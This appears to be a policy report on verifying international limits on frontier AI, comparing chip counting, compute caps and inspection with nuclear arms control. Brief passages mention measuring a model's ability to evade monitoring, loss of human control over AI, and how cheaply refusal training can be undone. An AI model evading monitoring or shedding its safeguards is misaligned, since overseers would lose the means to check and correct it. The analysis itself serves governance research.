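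A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a cap on computation. If a company finds a way to predict text better with the same chips, its model's perplexity score improves, so the limit still covers the gain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment making this point from a staff member at METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

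The measure leaves out half of the training. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for things such as solving problems and writing working code. Perplexity covers only pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples, which use a combined score for ability:

| Model | Loss | Ability score |
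|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Worse than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan also thinks a company could easily game the measure by changing its training so that the score got worse while the model stayed just as capable. Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

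Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much progress a limit on perplexity would not cover, based on reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ability still rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best of these models, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers so neatly, and companies under a limit would probably put more effort into whatever it did not cover.

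OpenAI designed its proposal for companies that want to keep AI under human control. Rival states would have to worry more about gaming of the test, because a state trying to cheat would want its models to look weak. They would also need a common test, since scores depend on the test passages and on how each developer divides text into fragments. Even with a common test, a score describes only the model that a state hands over. The score could help show that a state's declaration was correct, but inspectors would need other evidence that it was complete.

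Kaplan would also track how capable a model is overall after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what other countries fear. But testers can measure the first two only once the model exists, and by then the state may have crossed the limit.

A limit that rises over time could also cause trouble between states. A rival might object if a government could raise its own limit whenever it judged its safeguards good enough, as Israel objected to the expiry dates in the Iran agreement.

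### Would a state want to keep its promise?

Other countries can more easily believe a state's promise not to build superintelligence if keeping the promise serves that state's interest. Critics of a ban argue that keeping the promise would never do so, because whichever state stopped first would lose the race. Roussel and colleagues examine this argument in a model in which two states each either pause or race.

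Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI and both states suffer. The model counts a safe victory as worth 1 and measures the cost of catastrophe against it. If that cost is 10, racing brings an expected loss of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, which is more than the whole prize. Each state also considers how likely it is to win and how badly the loser would fare. Four situations can result:

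- Both states fear catastrophe so much that each pauses whatever the other does.
- Both fear it too little, and they race. This is most likely when they are closely matched.
- Each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and would otherwise race.
- The leading state pauses, but the one behind races in the hope of overtaking it.

Reassurance matters most in the third situation, where evidence that a rival had stopped could decide the outcome. In the fourth, the state behind would keep racing even if it fully believed the leader. In the model, a pause is also more likely when states are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence.

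The 15 per cent figure is the paper's own choice, based on surveys in which experts disagreed widely. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In the model, a ban can serve a state's interest, depending on how much governments fear losing control. Sweden's leaders reasoned similarly when they concluded that a bomb would make their country a more likely target.

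### Promising not to use superior AI

Patell and Guest study the third promise, and only for the United States. They assume that the country may build the most powerful AI, and they do not study a refusal to build it.

They worry that a rival might start a war to stop the United States from gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let it get its way in every area indefinitely. Two problems make an American promise of restraint hard to believe. The power shift problem is that the promise has to hold after the United States has become far stronger, when a penalty that looks enormous today might seem trivial. The type shift problem is that leaders and their aims change, and a rival may suspect that such power would make American leaders more aggressive.

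Their model shows why sunk costs fail. Suppose a war would cost the United States *c*, and using its advantage against the rival would be worth *V* to an aggressive American government and nothing to a peaceful one. The United States can pay a sum *m* now to persuade the rival not to attack. A peaceful government will pay if *m* is less than *c*. An aggressive one avoids the war and also gains *V* later, so it will pay if *m* is less than *c* + *V*. An aggressive government would therefore pay any sum that a peaceful one would, and the rival learns nothing from the payment about which kind it faces. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

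With tied hands, by contrast, the United States suffers the penalty *m* only if it breaks its word. If *m* is at least as large as *V*, even an aggressive government does better by keeping the promise. Both kinds of government would then make the promise, so the rival still could not tell which kind it faced, but it would have less need to know. A penalty that large is hard to find once other countries are too weak to impose one.

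Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. The United States could place valuable assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. But if it got them back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to break the promise. It might also be hard to find assets valuable enough, or to stop a much stronger United States from taking them back by force. Their best candidate is computer chips, which the United States could keep in large numbers in a country it did not control and use remotely as long as it kept its promise. The host could destroy the chips at the first sign of aggression, so an American attack would have to hit the rival and the host at the same time.

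A machine could also impose the penalty, for example by cutting power to military data centres if it detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the Iran agreement, under which UN sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Such a machine could be fooled into punishing an innocent state, which would make any government reluctant to install it.

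Foreclosure guarantees go further and try to make aggression impossible. The United States might build only AI that could not design decisive weapons, or AI that refused to do so whoever asked. Patell and Guest see four obstacles:

- Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has the model's file can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse.
- A rival would have to check every model it knew about and also be sure that there were no others.
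- A model that never designed a weapon might still make scientific discoveries that led to one.
- A safe model could help to build an unsafe successor.

The United States could take some weaker measures now. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its models should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over first strikes and secret weapons programmes. But new rules for AI-designed weapons might also alarm a rival, which could take them as a sign that such weapons were close.

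Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain. In their model the rival attacks if the war would cost it less than the loss it expects from waiting. Suppose the war would be a tenth as bad as American domination, so that the rival attacks if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance of domination. Reassurance halves its estimate of how likely the United States would be to use a decisive advantage against it (the numbers are invented):

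| | Rival is sure the United States will gain the advantage | Rival sees a 25% chance of it |
|---|---|---|
| Before reassurance: 60% chance of misuse | 60%: attacks | 15%: attacks |
| After reassurance: 30% chance of misuse | 30%: attacks | 7.5%: does not attack |

The same modest reassurance prevents a war only if the rival either doubts that the advantage will ever exist or expects to catch up. In the second case, American restraint has to last only until the rival catches up.

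Uncertainty about which state is ahead can also be dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. Two states might therefore each believe they are ahead, and go to war as a result.

A state that promised not to build such systems at all would face a milder power shift problem, because other countries would remain able to punish it as long as it kept its word or they caught a violation early. The type shift problem would remain, as it did for every state that gave up the bomb.

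### Is the bomb a good comparison?

Many researchers think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. The critics Hatz reviews point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the work, experts disagree about the risks, and AI is developing quickly and unpredictably.

Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful. Knowing that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful, and failed nuclear policies can be instructive too. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China might see a limit set just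 above the best American models as doing this.

The most important disagreement is about whether AI could give anyone a decisive advantage. Some analysts fear that it could find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles or build a nearly perfect missile defence, leaving the rival unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect espionage to erase any lead before it becomes decisive. Patell and Guest also think it far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible, because a state would have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could bear.

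If these sceptics are right, a state that broke an AI promise would still have to fear sanctions, the loss of allies or war, much as a state that secretly built a bomb does, so the nuclear cases would be a reasonable guide to what makes a promise believable. If they are wrong, other states might have to stop a cheat before it succeeded, and later penalties would have little effect. Governments may have to choose between these views without knowing which is correct. Rendall and colleagues warn that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

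## Which of the nuclear methods could work for AI?

Two rival states could agree to limit frontier training runs, the computations that produce the most capable AI models, by capping the number of operations used to train any one model. Of the promises a state could make about AI, this one most resembles a nuclear limit, because inspectors could check it by counting and measuring.

They would have to establish four things, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, who adapted a framework from the IAEA:

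- The declared computers did the work that the state says they did.
- That work was within the rules.
- The declared computers did no other large job.
- The state has no other large group of AI chips.

A cheating state would choose whichever check was easiest to get past, so one weak check would undermine the rest.

### What do declarations and laws add?

A state would begin by declaring its large data centres, their owners and the models being trained in them. Some governments have already asked companies for part of this information. The EU puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and in October 2023 US President Joe Biden ordered developers to report training runs above a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU and the United States both relied on companies' own figures and had no independent technical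 way to check them.

A state that lists its data centres gives away few secrets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Without inspection, the list is little better than a promise, but it makes a lie easier to expose. If a rival's satellites find a large data centre that isn't on the list, the state has broken its word, whatever the building is for.

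Employees can also compare the list with what they see at work. Baker and colleagues suggest showing staff some of their employer's declarations in confidence, letting them meet inspectors in person regularly, and rewarding those who report a violation. A secret project on the scale of today's leading models would have many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. The number of witnesses may fall as AI takes over more of the engineering, though people would probably still build and maintain the data centres.

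National laws matter more for AI than they did for the bomb, because private companies train many of the leading models and risk their business if they break the law. But a rival state cannot tell from a law whether the government has exempted a secret military project, and a later government can repeal the law. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI reporting in January 2025, 15 months after Biden signed it.

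### Are chips like reactor fuel?

Sweden found it harder to build a bomb once it depended on American reactor fuel that came with inspections. Advanced chips look like an even better source of leverage because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the fast memory AI chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML alone builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

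However, cutting off a state's chip supply puts pressure on it more slowly than cutting off its reactor fuel. A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, while a chip can work for several years. A state that loses its chip supply can keep training models with the chips it has, and it falls behind only gradually.

Some engineers want AI chips to need a fresh digital licence from time to time, much as a reactor needs fresh fuel. Ansari describes a scheme in which an unlicensed chip would drop to 1 per cent of its normal speed. The technology still needs research, but the political problem is probably worse, since few governments would let a rival slow their data centres. Researchers have suggested requiring several governments to agree before anyone could withhold a licence, but nobody has worked out the details.

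Sweden accepted conditions in return for American fuel, which gave it cheap electricity. American controls on selling advanced chips to China do not offer more chips in return for restraint. Hatz reviews a proposal for such a bargain, called "Chips for Peace" after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Its members would regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and deny chips to countries that stayed out. Hatz warns that a club of advanced states could deepen the division between countries with the technology and those without it, a complaint that many countries also make about the NPT.

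Controls that are too strict can backfire. Nuclear officials in Argentina and Brazil blamed an American export law for pushing their countries into secret enrichment, and Ansari cites a model in which excessive chip controls speed up the development of the rival's own chip industry. Estimates of how far behind China's chipmakers are vary widely.

Suppliers can see who buys chips, but export controls do not let them see how buyers use the chips. The controls also do not make the United States' own promises more believable, and China would want to check those too.

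### Rival inspectors in the data centre

An AI version of ABACC, the agency through which Argentina and Brazil inspect each other, would send American engineers into Chinese data centres and Chinese engineers into American ones. They could start with simple work, such as counting chips and installing cameras. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could begin this work immediately if governments let them in.

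Counting chips reveals how much computing power a country has, but inspectors need much more information to establish what the chips are doing. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that this information could show them how quickly a state can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Inspectors might also see private data or parts of a model.

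Brazil solved a similar problem at Resende by covering its centrifuges and letting inspectors see the pipes around them. Researchers are looking for something in a data centre that inspectors could observe in the same way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes recording evidence of all traffic between a cluster of computers and the outside world, so that nobody has to trust the processors inside. Inspectors could use the record to check a state's account of what the cluster did, but not to find a cluster the state never declared.

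Inspectors could also make sure that a data centre is badly suited to training. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to everything else. The chips could still serve users efficiently, and inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. Similarly, Sweden's light-water reactors made electricity well but were a poor source of weapons-grade plutonium. New ways of training models over slow connections are making this restriction on data centres less reliable.

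Inspectors could check what a training run did by repeating small parts of it. Baker and colleagues propose doing this on a cluster that both sides secure. The inspectors would supply and guard the machines, while the inspected state would control everything that left the building. Ideally, the inspectors would leave with little more than a pass or fail result. But Scher and Thiergart call computers that both sides trust "a tall order".

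ABACC also benefited from the rough equality between Argentina and Brazil. The United States and China are less evenly matched in chips. China has about 1.1 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. The country with fewer chips may fear that a cap would lock in its rival's lead, and Daley argues that a leader expecting a decisive advantage has little reason to accept monitoring. Mutual inspection is most plausible if each side thinks any lead will be small and temporary.

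A neutral agency could more easily convince both sides that it was not stealing secrets, but it would take longer to set up and lack a great power's intelligence services. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a national inspection office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. A joint secretariat like ABACC's could then examine any discrepancies.

### Counting chips like uranium

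Inspectors of AI could draw up a balance for computing time, much as South Africa's inspectors did for uranium:

chips × hours = declared work + idle time + unexplained difference

Inspectors can use chip inventories to estimate how much computing was available to a state. Training records, power readings and other measurements help them check the state's account of how much it used. If the unexplained difference is too small for a forbidden training run, the state has probably kept its promise on those computers.

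How accurate the count must be depends on the cap. Suppose a country has one million AI chips and inspectors can count them only to within 1 per cent (the numbers are invented). That leaves up to 10,000 chips unaccounted for. If each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, then in 90 days they perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

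Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Four of the proposals include a strict cap on training, set at 10²⁴ operations in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two.

| Proposed cap | Time 10,000 chips would need to reach it | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Share of the country's million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | about 320 | 0.03% |
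| 10²⁵ | 29 days | about 3,200 | 0.3% |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years | about 320,000 | 32% |

A 1 per cent error in the count hardly matters under the highest cap, but it makes the lowest one impossible to verify by counting alone. If the cap halved every year to keep up with better training methods, it would fall from the highest of these figures to the lowest in about ten years, and inspectors would need to count a thousand times more accurately.

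Chips are in one respect easier to count than uranium, because each is a separate object that can carry its own serial number. Inspectors don't have to estimate the contents of unevenly mixed cylinders. The uncertainty comes mainly from chips that nobody has registered. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. At the rate in the example, a million chips could exceed even the highest cap within 90 days. But they are unlikely to be in one place, and a million is only a rough upper limit on the largest cluster that could be hidden.

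Future chips are a smaller problem because inspectors could follow each one from the few factories that make them to a registered data centre. Ansari thinks a chip registry could be ready fairly soon and describes a way to check roughly where a registered chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Setting up and running several dozen of these servers might cost less than $1 million over several years.

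Governments would have to search for chips that are already missing from the records. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellite images reliably reveal data centres using more than about 10 megawatts, the power drawn by roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites are much harder to recognise, and a state that tried to hide a larger one might succeed. Both authors acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

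To complete the balance, inspectors would need to know how much computation the chips had done as well as how many chips there were. If their estimate for a million declared chips were off by 1 per cent, they could miss as much computation as 10,000 hidden chips would perform. As with South Africa's waste, taking more readings would not help if every meter had the same fault. Baker and colleagues therefore think external sensors are most useful where a small amount of undeclared computing would not matter much.

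Computing also leaves no waste that inspectors can measure years later, so someone has to record the power use and the computing work at the time. Those records could help a rival estimate when a laboratory runs its experiments.

### Can a state prove that it has deleted a model?

Inspectors in South Africa could weigh the uranium recovered from the bomb cores to confirm that the cores were gone. Inspectors who watch a company wipe a disk can confirm that this disk no longer holds the model, but they can't tell whether other disks hold copies.

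A state could prove more by dismantling hardware. Repairing a crushed chip would take at least as long as buying a new one, so crushing chips meets the standard that inspectors applied to South Africa's bomb parts. A less wasteful option is to cut the power to a data centre and keep checking that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort at a known site.

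South Africa kept its bomb uranium in a guarded vault, and a state might do something similar with a dangerous model. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the model in one data centre, and monitoring that site closely. This would work only if nobody had already taken a copy elsewhere.

Past training records, like South Africa's logbooks, could still show how much time the declared chips had left over for a model that the state didn't declare. Cloud companies already record which chips their customers use and for how long, for billing. Inspectors could check these records against outside sources such as chipmakers' sales records and electricity bills, much as they could check Sweden's account of its heavy water against Canadian records.

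Inspectors would also have to know that nobody had rewritten the files. In South Africa, inspectors dated the paper and ink of the records. Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit that could provide a similar check for digital records. During training, chips would regularly save a snapshot of the model and calculate a short fingerprint of it. They would send only the fingerprint to a server that the inspectors trust, so the model would stay secret. If inspectors later examined a snapshot that had been changed, its fingerprint would not match the one on the server. They could also repeat the training between two snapshots to see whether the first led to the second. Researchers are still working out how to make such a record hard to fake.

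Governments could tell companies now to keep their training records, before any agreement exists. Iraq's experience suggests this would be worth the expense, because Iraq could never fully prove that it had destroyed weapons once it had destroyed the paperwork. The records would contain some of a company's most valuable secrets, so the company would need to store them at least as securely as its models.

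### How ready is the technology?

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and identified six largely independent ways ("layers") to check large-scale AI work. Each could in principle address all four questions that inspectors face.

| Layer | How it would help | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips produce a signed record of their own work | Some features exist, but they are not secure enough |
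| Devices that record data passing between chips | Inspectors compare the traffic with the declared work | Needs research, and the strongest version needs new hardware |
| Sensors for power and other physical signs | Inspectors check that the declared work accounts for all the activity | Needs research and probably a jointly secured cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work |
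| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Could start soon, with similar doubts |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence without the other state's consent | Already in use, but hard for third parties to check |

Combining several layers would give more assurance than repeating one. In Iraq, for example, a second inspection was of little use when inspectors returned to the same declared sites. The layers that rely on people could also protect the technical ones, since a state would need staff to help it tamper with the equipment.

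Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view of how ready these methods are. They think governments could verify many agreements quite soon if they gave inspectors enough physical access, because access can often make up for missing technology. But most of the mechanisms in their survey still need years of research.

The most ambitious designs are hardware-enabled guarantees. A small security processor would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant casing. It would monitor the chip and could prove to an inspector that the chip's work stayed within agreed rules, without revealing the model. Some versions could also block forbidden work.

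Each side would have to trust a device that the other might have helped to build. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) offers several solutions. Rival blocs could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. They could also fit it with two processors, one from each bloc, and have it lock if the two gave different results. Each major bloc could also keep a representative at the factory at all times.

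Inspectors would then take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand and 1,000 devices were faulty, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 5,000 faulty devices, it would be over 99 per cent. Sampling is good at catching large-scale tampering but might miss a few bad devices. Missing a few matters less for a cap on training, because a state would need thousands of chips to break it, than for preventing the theft of a model, where one compromised device might be enough.

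Estimates of how soon such devices could be ready differ partly because they refer to different designs. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop guarantees inside the chips themselves and another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use, or five and a half to eight years in total. Ansari also rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are generally the least mature, although physical inspection is an exception and could start now.

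The delay matters because inspectors are relying on chip production remaining limited to a few producers, and that may change. Funding has also been scarce. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for hardware-enabled guarantees in 2024, with another $2–10 million expected for related work in 2025.

None of these methods would stop researchers from finding techniques that make a cap on computation less useful. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including ways to find covert projects and to monitor high-risk laboratories. Sweden's attempt to confine its weapons scientists to protection research suggests that such limits would be difficult to check.

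### Assurance and spying

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to allow three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have helped, but they would also have given each side a chance to spy. The two countries eventually signed a treaty that did not ban underground tests. Each government had based its number on how much doubt it could accept, and Daley stresses that neither number came from a scientific calculation.

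Daley argues that demands for assurance and fears of spying would feed each other in an AI agreement:

1. A state fears that inspectors will learn more than they need to, so it restricts what they can see.
2. Its rival becomes less sure that the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's government point to this doubt and demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying.

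Better AI could make this worse. Analysts could use it to detect a forbidden training run from power readings, but also to learn about a laboratory's plans from the same readings. A state would have to consider what its rival might extract from today's data with the AI of five years from now, and might refuse an inspection system because the system could reveal too much.

Inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. Iraq's restrictions on inspectors in the 1990s are a fairly good example of this problem, while Brazil and the IAEA avoided it at Resende. Whether AI inspections could avoid it too probably depends on how well engineers can separate evidence of compliance from other information.

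Daley calls this separation filterability and makes it the first remedy. The inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told. Experts should also test how much a rival could work out by combining many harmless-looking answers. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but protecting a whole inspection system against a powerful state would be much harder.

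Nuclear scientists have made more progress on a similar problem. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) develops a method in which inspectors compare a warhead with a reference warhead that they already accept as genuine. A foil of unknown composition scrambles the measurements, so inspectors can tell whether the two match but cannot work out the design. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, but that nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will cause harm. Counting chips and measuring power are also physical tests, which is a good reason to base the first AI agreements on them.

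The second remedy addresses doubts about whether cheating could be detected. Critics of a test ban could always argue that the Soviets might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The technique was real, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions, and each side chose the ones that suited it. Daley wants a jointly trusted panel to test such objections under conditions agreed in advance and publish its conclusions without revealing how to cheat. Politicians could still reject the findings, but they would find it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever a deal came close.

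Finally, the two countries' experts should test equipment together before their governments settle on negotiating positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too fast for such a long process, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially. The equipment would also have to give a warning during training, because a warning would be too late once a company had finished a model and copied it.

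Daley expects these remedies to slow the cycle rather than end it. They also depend on both governments wanting an agreement, which was no longer true of the United States and Iraq after 1998.

### What have governments agreed so far?

Companies and governments are already using some of the technology on a small scale. Microsoft sells a service that uses confidential computing, which protects data from the owner of the machine that processes it, and *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) reports similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing secrets. The partners in these projects largely trust each other, but Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips could resist a hostile state that physically holds them.

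Talks between the United States and China have so far concentrated on communication. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls, one of the main things the United States could offer in a bargain. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that six days after Bessent's proposal, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for such incidents. They also planned a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits for November.

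When Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen that month, they agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how this will work. A rival would find compliance very hard to check, because a military computer could run the same software whether or not a person approves its decisions.

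Older inspection practices are also weakening. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and recommend building confidence through openness, with measures like those the superpowers used during the Cold War. The incident channel is one such measure. It is more like the 1980 cooperation agreement between Argentina and Brazil, which included no inspections, than like ABACC, which began inspections in 1992.
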